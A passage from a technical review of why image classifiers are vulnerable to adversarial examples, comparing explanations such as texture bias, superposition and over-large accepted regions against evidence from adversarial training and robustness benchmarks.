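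*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) went beyond correlations by changing the level of detail directly. The study began with networks trained to make their internal representations more like recorded activity in the human visual system, which makes the networks harder to fool. Networks were more robust when more of an attack's energy fell in the human band, which covers patterns that repeat every four to eight pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The rank correlation was 0.98.

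They then trained other networks to rely on that band by scrambling the information outside it in up to half of the training images. These networks did not become more resistant, and some became less so. Steering networks towards coarse detail made them only slightly more resistant, even though the shift in detail was much larger than in the brain-guided networks. These experiments don't test shape bias itself, because level of detail is not the same as shape. They do count against the simpler idea that networks are vulnerable mainly because they look at detail that is too fine. They also show that even a near-perfect correlation can reveal little about the cause.

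### The wider claim about easy cues

Geirhos and colleagues described texture as a possible "shortcut", which suggests a broader claim that networks may learn whichever cue most easily predicts the training labels, whether or not people would consider it relevant. Burgert and colleagues' results fit this claim well, since the preferred cue varied with the kind of image. The broader claim could be true even if ordinary ImageNet networks depend more on local shape than on texture.

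It is also a weaker explanation of adversarial examples. A network that recognises cows by the green field around them uses an easy cue, but an attacker would have to change the whole field to remove it. An easy cue makes a network vulnerable to small changes only if those changes can reverse the cue, as they can with non-robust features.

Among the proposed causes, texture bias offers the most hope that better training could remove the fault. Training on repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81% without any change to its design. Mummadi and colleagues found a considerable effect from an even smaller intervention, in which they adjusted only the settings that scale and shift the internal signals of a network trained on ordinary photographs. They concluded that ordinary networks already learn shape features but give them little weight.

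But reducing texture bias has not made networks safe from attack. Chen and colleagues' resistant ResNet-50 chose shape 70% of the time and still misclassified almost two thirds of the attacked images, including many it would have classified correctly without the attack. Texture bias is at most a partial cause of adversarial examples, and the handwritten digits show that they can occur without it.

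Repainting also worked only because the researchers knew which cue they wanted to remove. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that their network did badly on blurred images because it had come to rely on sharp edges, which are common in paintings. Similarly, if developers broke the link between a learned evaluator's scores and a known surface cue, such as an answer's length, the evaluator might then rely more on another cue they had not thought to check.

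## Superposition: features that share the same directions

Superposition concerns how a network stores the properties it relies on, whereas texture bias and non-robust features concern which properties those are. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers called the activation vector. Many researchers think a network represents a property such as "contains fur" or "is written in French" as a direction in the space of these vectors. They call such properties features, in a narrower sense than Ilyas and colleagues did. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each number in the activation vector by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds up the products.

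If two features are represented by perpendicular directions, neither affects the reading of the other. But a space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks do this, and called it superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature changes the readings of all the features it overlaps with.

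### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, then approximately reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b sets a threshold for each reconstructed value. In one experiment, the model compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

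The pentagon works because few features are active at once. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds cos 72°, or 0.31, to the reading of each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a threshold of 0.31 removes the positive ones. The arrangement fails when both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, because its reading is then 0.62. But if the features are independent and each is active a tenth of the time, both neighbours of a given feature are active in only 1% of inputs.

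### How an attack adds up the overlaps

Features that share directions interfere much less in larger spaces. Suppose a network stores 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, in random directions of length 1. The overlap between two of them is typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, and is as often negative as positive. If 20 features are fully active, their overlaps mostly cancel, and the reading of any other feature is typically off by about 0.14. A fully active feature reads about 1, so a threshold of 0.5 removes nearly all of this noise.

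An attacker can choose the signs. To make the network detect a target feature that is absent, the attacker slightly raises every feature that overlaps positively with the target and lowers every feature that overlaps negatively. The average size of an overlap is 0.025, so changes of 0.01 each move the target's reading by

9,999 × 0.01 × 0.025 ≈ 2.5.

With random signs, the same changes would move it by about 0.03. These contributions average 0.00025, so the threshold would remove any one of them alone, but it applies to their sum. Changes of 0.002 each are enough to push that sum above 0.5.

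Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review what it would take to rule out such failures. For one linear reading to work for every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions, m, has to grow almost as fast as k², because k overlaps of about 1/√m can add up to k/√m. So 1,000 dimensions can handle arbitrary combinations of a few dozen features at best, while the attack changes 10,000 features.

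The size of the attack depends on whether it is measured in feature values or in activations. In feature values, the change has a Euclidean length of 0.01 × √9,999, or about 1, the same as switching on the target feature. Spreading the change over all the features moves the target's reading 2.5 times as far as switching on the target alone, and the best possible distribution moves it about 3.3 times as far. In activation space, however, the same change has a length of at least 2.5, and no change of that length could move the reading further than a step straight along the target's direction. Overlap therefore helps only an attacker who can move many features with a small change to the input. This is easy in the toy models, where the features are the inputs. In an image classifier, the attacker controls pixels, and earlier layers determine which features a small change in pixels can move.

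### Robustness as the overlap grows

To test the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability, Elhage and colleagues used the toy model's weights to calculate harmful changes to its inputs, limiting each change to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, according to Shi and colleagues' account of the experiment.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this experiment to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data of different sparsity, because models store more features when the features are sparser. Under the calculated attacks, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability also rose with features per dimension under a more standard gradient attack, except for a sharp dip, which they could not explain,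 where the models stored features in opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of superposition, although they argue that this should hide part of the effect rather than create it.

They then reversed the experiment and trained models on attacks. At the same sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models. In the pair that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference on average as the attack-trained one. The attack-trained models were also more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so how the directions are arranged probably matters too.

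Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which they could compute the right answer after any change to the input. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the class with the most evidence is correct. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes k scores from them. The table shows how often the networks still chose the correct class under attacks of size 0.2.

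| Width of the network (m) | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The results in the table are evidence against the explanation that more classes simply make the task more delicate by bringing the two leading classes closer together. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%. With one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

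Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best attack from class s to class t. It changes each input coordinate in proportion to v·(w_t − w_s), where v is the direction in which the network stores that coordinate, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which it reads the scores for s and t. Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). If the direction for class 3 is halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 instead has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the attack lowers the evidence for it by 1.4 times as much as it raises the evidence for class 2, even though a person would consider evidence for class 3 irrelevant to the choice between the other two.

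In their experiments, attacks found by gradient search closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This match is weak evidence that overlap does harm, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and a gradient attack on a linear network should follow it whether or not any directions overlap. The accuracy figures are better evidence.

### Why attacks might transfer

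Two networks can store the same features in different arrangements. If one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other, each pair of features overlaps by the same amount in both networks, and the best attack is the same. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the data determine the arrangement by varying which classes' evidence tended to appear together in an input. When the classes were independent, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to occur with one partner, 33% of attacks transferred. When all the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

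This explains something that the accounts based on leftover weights and dimples do not. It could also explain why Nakkiran's adversarial images fooled one network and hardly any others, if the images exploited overlaps specific to that network.

The image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch also arranged their classes consistently, with similar classes such as cats and dogs closer together. But when they took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, accuracy was close to 100% and the classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between runs. If the theory is right, attacks that depend on this last layer should transfer less well between such highly accurate networks. The transfer rates above come from the synthetic task, so they don't test this prediction.

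### Image classifiers

Overlap between feature directions is common in large networks. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a 512-dimensional vector, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from a 4,096-dimensional vector. It is much less certain whether this overlap causes their adversarial inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the class scores of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they compared the effect on the eight classes other than the source and target with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the high correlation follows from the design of the narrowest network, where two numbers determine all ten scores, so raising one score must also change the others.

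Their accuracy figures are harder to fit to the theory. These are the results for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value:

| Dimensions before the ten class scores | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In the synthetic task, giving each class its own dimension eliminated adversarial inputs. Here it raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points, although the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Relative to ordinary accuracy, the widest network was no more robust than the narrowest. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on noisy or blurred images did improve with width. But the results also imply that something other than overlap in the last layer makes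 the widest network easy to fool, possibly overlap in earlier layers. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and leave open whether it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned collection. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other cause. However, the activations of attack-trained networks may vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much.

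They also counted how many learned directions each image activated. In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by disturbing many features at once. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, yet that attack also fools ordinary networks easily. A large increase in active features may therefore be typical of strong attacks but not necessary for an attack to succeed.

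Another way of counting features gives more mixed results. Shi and colleagues report that Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Adversarial training sometimes raised this number, mainly on simple tasks where the network had spare capacity. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how much this mechanism matters in deep networks generally.

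### Which features does a robust model drop?

In the linear explanation, small changes to input coordinates add up. In superposition, small changes to features add up in the same way, each weighted by how much that feature overlaps with the one being attacked. Both effects can operate together, because the effects of pixel changes on each feature also add up. The non-robust features explanation is less similar. There, the attacker reverses a pattern that really predicts the label, whereas an attack through superposition can use features that carry no information about the label, as long as they overlap with one that does. Under the superposition explanation, whether a feature is fragile depends partly on how the network stores it.

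Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. In a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, he multiplied 30 features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary models dropped none at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

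The experiment's settings almost guarantee this result. The average input has a length of at least 0.9, and the attacks could be a tenth as long, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. No model could store such a feature reliably under that attack, even in a dimension of its own. The task was also to rebuild the input, so there were no labels for a feature to predict. His first experiment, in which all features were equally strong, is more informative. Models trained on attacks dropped more features there too, generally those that interfered more with the others.

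### Better training could mean more overlap

If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, lowering a network's test error doesn't protect it and may make it more vulnerable. Suppose the network with 1,000 dimensions learns 30,000 more features, each useful on a few rare inputs. With 20 features active at a time, the ordinary noise in a reading stays at about 0.14, so the new features can only improve accuracy. But changes of 0.01 to all the features now move a target feature's reading by about 10 instead of 2.5.

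Adding dimensions reduces interference. With the original 10,000 features, 4,000 dimensions would reduce the shift from 2.5 to about 1.3, and 10,000 dimensions would eliminate interference by allowing every feature a perpendicular direction. Larger networks have more dimensions, but they also tend to store more features. Stevinson and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders need more directions for larger models, and they expect superposition to persist at scale. Gorton and Lewis describe removing superposition as a trade-off, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one.

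Regularisation may not help either. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in vision transformers without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions holding 95% of the activation variance fell from 29 to 6, and the attacks followed the overlaps between classes more closely. Weight decay shrinks leftover weights, so it could reduce one source of adversarial inputs while increasing another.

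A reward model usually reads a single score from its last layer, so it has no classes to keep apart. It would instead be vulnerable to features that are unrelated to quality but overlap with the direction of the score. Suppose that direction is one of the 10,000 in the example, and an optimiser can switch other features fully on. The 100 features that overlap most with the score have an average overlap of about 0.08, so activating all of them gives a score of about 8, compared with 1 from a fully active quality feature. A hundred features chosen at random would typically shift the score by 0.3. Ordinary answers would almost never contain the harmful combination, so a test set would not reveal it. This calculation does not show whether any actual text could activate those 100 features together, and none of these experiments involved a reward model.

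## Networks trained against attacks: what improves and what remains

The obvious remedy for adversarial inputs made by small changes is to train a network on them, and researchers have done this since the earliest work on the problem. They can use the resulting networks to measure how much of the weakness such training removes, and to compare the explanations, most of which predict a particular change in a network that has learned to resist attack.

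### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training consists of two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, credits the standard formulation to Madry and colleagues, who look for the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where no entry of δ may exceed ε. The inner problem searches for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss L on a training image x with label y. The outer problem adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these altered images. After each adjustment the search begins again, because the change that did most damage to the old weights may be harmless to the new ones.

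Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method. It starts from a random point within ε of the image and repeats the step

x ← Π( x + α·sign(∇ₓL) ),

where α is the step size and Π pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original. In Durgule's experiments on small pictures of clothing, the attack took 20 steps, each a quarter of ε long. Training on such attacks takes about twenty times as much computation as ordinary training.

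For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change lowers the score for the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training of a logistic classifier therefore minimises the average of

ln( 1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) ) ),

with labels y of 1 or −1 and a threshold term b. In the earlier example with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, ε‖w‖₁ is 5.9 for a change of one brightness step. Each image has to score 5.9 points higher on the correct side to have the same loss as it would without an attack. The classifier can achieve this by raising its scores or by shrinking weights that contribute little to them. Once an image scores well above that level, the pressure on the weights fades, whereas an ordinary weight penalty never lets up. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained deep networks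 successfully on attacks with ε = 0.25, but a penalty on the first layer's total weight with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% errors on its own training set.

Their 2014 experiments used the single-step attack and weighted ordinary and attacked images equally. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached 0.78%. When the trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

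Attacks computed on the original network fooled the trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than attacks computed on the trained network itself, which suggests that 17.9% was too optimistic. An attacker who can see a network's gradients should do at least as well as one who can't. The trained network's gradients probably no longer showed reliably which changes to an input would fool it. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and it makes a network look robust to anyone who attacks it by following the gradient.

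### How much robustness has this achieved?

To measure robust accuracy, researchers count the test images that a network still classifies correctly under every attack they try. The true figure is the same or lower, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. The choice of attack matters considerably. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classifies 60.44% of images under the weakest attack and 48.10% under the strongest. There also seems to be no easy substitute for counting failures. In Durgule's small study, the loss rose in much the same way during an attack on networks with very different robust accuracies.

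Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two follow the gradients of different loss functions, and a third looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients, so a defense cannot stop it by masking gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended networks when they introduced AutoAttack, and often found that the original evaluations had overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

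RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to published networks. In late 2020, its best CIFAR-10 network classified 65.87% of images correctly when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The network Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scored 44.04%, and an ordinary network scored 0.00%. Three published defences scored below 0.3%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard and compares their accuracy on ordinary images with that of networks trained without attacks. The last column of the table gives the average difference for networks whose exact design also has a published result from ordinary training.

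| Images | Largest change allowed | Best accuracy under attack | Same network on ordinary images | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

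The newest network on the list dates from 2024, so unlisted networks may have done better. All four record holders also went through a step after training that makes their internal features sparser, so their results are not due to adversarial training alone.

The increase from 0% to 75% is substantial, but attacks within the per-value limit still change the answer for about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images that the best network otherwise classifies correctly. The proportion is about the same on ImageNet and twice as high on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Progress on CIFAR-10 has also slowed. Accuracy under attack rose about 22 points between the 2018 network and late 2020, and has risen about nine points since.

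More training data could make networks more robust. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data with d dimensions, learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an accurate one, with the number needed for robustness growing at least in proportion to √d. Some of the leading networks are therefore trained on additional images generated by diffusion models.

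### Attacks that the training did not include

Each of these figures applies to only one kind of change, up to one size. A change of 0.5 to a single pixel value has a Euclidean length of 0.5, which is within the limit in the table's second row but 16 times the limit in the first. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, more than three times the limit in the second row. A network can therefore resist every change under one limit without resisting every change under the other. Bunzel warns that robust accuracy may differ for other kinds of change.

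Changing only how an attack searches for adversarial examples can defeat adversarial training. Zhang and Zhu trained networks on single-step attacks, and a many-step attack still fooled those networks. Adversarial training also does not reliably improve accuracy on corrupted images. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified such images less accurately than the ordinary version did.

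An attacker who does not need to keep the input close to a real photograph can start from random noise and search until the network is confident about some class. This kind of search led researchers to another explanation of adversarial inputs.

### The accepted-region hypothesis

Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli proposed in March 2026 that networks accept far too much of the input space as belonging to each class. If the region that a network confidently calls "cat" fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog or an aeroplane must lie close to it. For an image of D pixel values between 0 and 1, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* defines the accepted region for a class c as

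{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the class.

To find points in this region, they generate an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly move it along the gradient of ln p(c | x), resetting any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. They stop once p(c | x) exceeds 0.9. They repeat this from different noise images to collect up to a million samples.

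Strictly speaking, the region has all D dimensions, because a tiny enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The useful question is how many directions it extends in substantially. The first of their two measures is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, then it equals

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Samples that vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in any other have a participation ratio of 20. If they vary in only three directions, with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2, because most of the variation is in one direction.

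The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first is below a given value m with probability 1 − m^(−d). The second neighbour is typically 3.5% further away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only about 0.14% further in 500. Fitting this formula to the measured ratios gives an estimate of d. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the large values in the table are lower bounds.

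| Samples | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Photographs of scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
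| CLIP, prompts for the same scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension. With ten distinguishable steps in each direction, a 20-dimensional region contains 10^20 images and a 3,060-dimensional one contains 10^3060.

CLIP has no fixed classes, so its accepted region for a given text was defined as all images whose similarity to that text was at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs reach only about 0.3 for a vague description, and random noise reaches about 0.25. The search still found images above 0.6 for every prompt, and all of them looked like noise. The region for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the regions for descriptions of real scenes.

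### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model the accepted region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point. The average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, because two random pixel values differ by an average squared amount of 1/6. The second is zero unless the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in its own directions.

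The paper draws the radii uniformly between 6 and 30, which gives an R of 19.3. With d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or 509, and the second is zero. With d = 3,060, the first term is 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, for a total of about 13. The paper reports about 50 for its simulation with a full-dimensional ellipsoid. The formula gives a lower figure because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R, which ignores how narrow the ellipsoid is along its shorter axes. Calculating the distance to the ellipsoid itself gives a little over 50.

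The distance shrinks from 22.6 to 3.6 by the formula, or to about 7 in the simulation. But changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an attack of length only 1.74, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail under much shorter attacks. The ellipsoid model therefore accounts for the direction of the trend but not for how small real attacks can be.

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have accepted regions with fewer dimensions, and that these regions are further from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the regions' dimension fell by either measure. The squared distance from a random noise image to the accepted region was close to zero for the regions with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Distances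 from photographs were slightly shorter than distances from noise, and the two were strongly correlated.

### Does the size of the region cause the weakness?

This evidence is correlational. The 18 networks came from different research groups and differ in design and training data as well as robustness, and none was trained specifically to shrink its accepted regions. Robustness could therefore make the regions smaller, or adversarial training could change something else that causes both. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its accepted regions ranged from 1,397 dimensions for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. So a network can become considerably more robust while some of its regions still extend in almost every direction.

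Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images show that a classifier can be hard to fool even when the region it assigns to a class is far larger than the class itself. The left half of each image is static and the right half is all black or all white, so each class varies in 5,000 dimensions, one for each pixel of static. Suppose a linear classifier averages the right half, and its score for "white" is 20 times the amount by which that average exceeds 0.5. It then calls an image white with at least 90% confidence whenever the average exceeds 0.61. That region extends in nearly all 10,000 dimensions and includes a huge number of images whose right half is slightly bright static instead of solid white. Yet turning a black image into a "white" one still takes a change of more than 0.5 per pixel across the right half.

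In this example, the oversized region allows many inputs that score too high, but none that can be reached by a small change to a real image. Whether a small change can cause an error depends on the distance from real images to the region the network gets wrong, and dimension alone does not determine that distance.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers draw their samples. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a million samples of it would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The search on an ordinary network ends almost where it began, so its samples are nearly identical to the starting noise and have nearly the same ratio, 3,060. For images of ImageNet size, a million samples of noise would give about 131,000, and Salvatore and colleagues report just over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50. These figures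 show that an ordinary network will confidently assign almost any noise image to any class after a slight alteration. They don't show the shape of the whole region, because the search never reaches the parts far from the noise.

On the most robust networks, the search moves a squared distance of about 600 from its starting noise. The average between two random images is 512, so the search has largely overwritten the noise. The samples could vary in fewer directions because the search had to go further. If so, the two predictions are not independent, since the dimension and the distance are both measured from the same searches.

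Robust networks are also less confident on photographs, which affects where the search stops. They typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to the right class, while ordinary networks often assign at least 95%. A fixed threshold of 90% therefore includes most correctly classified photographs for an ordinary network but excludes many of them for a robust one. For some robust networks, Salvatore and colleagues had to add noise or momentum to make the search succeed, and for two combinations of network and class it never succeeded. A fairer comparison would use the same search in every case, starting from photographs as well as noise, and set each network's threshold so that the same share of real images reaches it.

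In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), including Ganguli, used another method. They started from a training image of a different class and restricted the search to a random d-dimensional slice of the input space. A slice and a region generally meet once their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the input space (3,072 for CIFAR-10). If the search starts to succeed at d = 50, for instance, the region has about 3,022 dimensions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that every class's region has more than 3,000 dimensions.

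The earlier paper therefore agrees about ordinary networks, but it found that networks with better accuracy and more resistance to corrupted images had accepted regions with *more* dimensions. Both results could be right, because resistance to corruption differs from resistance to attack. The slice method also measures something slightly different, since it depends on how wide the region appears from the starting point, and a nearby region looks wider than a distant one of the same size. A high dimension measured this way partly reflects how close the region is, so it is a weaker explanation of why the region is close.

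The comparison with photographs also holds for grainy pictures, which people recognise even though they vary in more directions than clean ones. If the photographs' pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, adding random grain with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises their participation ratio from 10 to about 27, still far below the 250 of the most robust networks.

### Which explanation predicted the changes?

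Few studies have tested several explanations under the same conditions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, did so by removing one suspected cause at a time from ordinarily trained networks and attacking the resulting networks with the fast gradient sign method.

In one set of experiments, researchers first reduced the size of the weights in a digit classifier, as the linear explanation suggests. This changed how confident the network was in its mistakes but had no consistent effect on how many it made. Next they removed the requirement that the probabilities of all classes add up to 1, because that requirement forces a network to favour some class even for a meaningless input. The network became less confident in its mistakes and withstood weak attacks better, but it did worse under strong ones. A final layer that removed both suspected causes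 did better under attack than an ordinary one. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they left out the training images that ten small networks had all misclassified. Accuracy under attack rose and ordinary accuracy fell slightly, which fits the view that fitting odd examples harmfully distorts a network's decision boundary.

Li and colleagues conclude that geometric causes of adversarial examples are more direct and that statistical ones mainly make the network more confident in its errors. This conclusion is tentative because they used a weak, single-step attack to keep the differences visible. Their modified final layers may have masked the gradient, which such an attack can't rule out.

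Adversarial training offers a broader comparison, because each explanation predicts that it should change something specific.

| Explanation | What should change | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | The output becomes less steep | Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could predict attack success from gradient size |
| Boundary tilting | The boundary turns and moves away from the data | Paiton and colleagues found it further away and flatter |
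| Off-manifold directions | Sensitivity falls mainly off the manifold | Srinivas and Bordt found robust networks more robust off the manifold than on it |
| Dimpled manifold | The dimples get deeper and sharper | The greater distance fits, but the flatter boundary does not |
| Non-robust features | The network gives up useful patterns and loses accuracy | Bunzel found an average loss on every benchmark |
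| Texture bias | The network relies more on shape | It did, but Gavrikov and Keuper found that shape bias did not reliably predict resistance |
| Superposition | The network stores fewer overlapping features | Gorton and Lewis found this in toy models, while the evidence from deep networks is mixed |
| Accepted region | The region extends in fewer directions | Salvatore and colleagues found a fall from about 3,060 to 250 |

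Nearly every explanation accounts for some of the effects of adversarial training, so these effects are weak evidence for one explanation over another. Adversarial training changes the steepness of the output, the position of the boundary and the choice of features all at once. The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, for example, fits several explanations. Ilyas and colleagues would expect it because the network gives up patterns that predict the label, but it would also follow from the dimpled manifold model or from a shortage of training data for a harder task.

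Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot explain their result, because robust networks compress the whole accepted region instead of just ignoring certain features. This argument is not decisive either. Ignoring a pattern should by itself enlarge the region, since the network then accepts images with or without that pattern. But the features the network uses instead may be harder to produce from noise. The search would then have to change more of the image, and the samples might vary in fewer directions.

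The failed predictions are more informative because they count against sharper dimples and against texture bias as the main cause. The strongest test would change one suspected cause without training on attacks. Shao and colleagues did this for the level of detail that networks use, and resistance to attacks did not improve. For the accepted-region hypothesis, the corresponding experiment would train a network to shrink its accepted regions and measure its robust accuracy. If robustness did not improve, the trend across the 18 networks would be much weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

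The best-supported description so far is that adversarial training makes a network's output change less steeply with its input and moves the decision boundary farther from the examples. Steep outputs and nearby boundaries can each have several causes, including leftover weights, overlapping features and real but fragile patterns. Adversarial training reduces the combined effect of these causes, but we can't tell from this reduction how much each contributed.

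### Noise that outscores photographs

Adversarial training has helped much less with inputs far from the training data. One of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues sampled had a robust accuracy of 71.07%. For its "horse", "dog" and "deer" classes, whose accepted regions had participation ratios between 80 and 140, the search produced recognisable animals. For most of the other classes, it still produced images that a person would reject as noise. Even where the robust networks' regions had fewer dimensions, the main directions of variation in samples from them matched those in real photographs only slightly better than chance.

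The network assigned each of these noise images a probability above 90%, although robust networks typically give a correctly recognised photograph only 60% to 70%. CLIP similarly scores noise at least 0.6 for a description, but real photographs only about 0.3. If either network were used as an evaluator, a search for the highest-scoring image would not favour photographs.

These images lie far outside the range that adversarial training covers. The search on the most robust networks moved about 24 units from its starting point, while an attack during training moves an image by at most 1.74. Developers could also train the network to reject the noise images, but Goodfellow and colleagues tried this remedy with random static, and a single gradient step defeated it.

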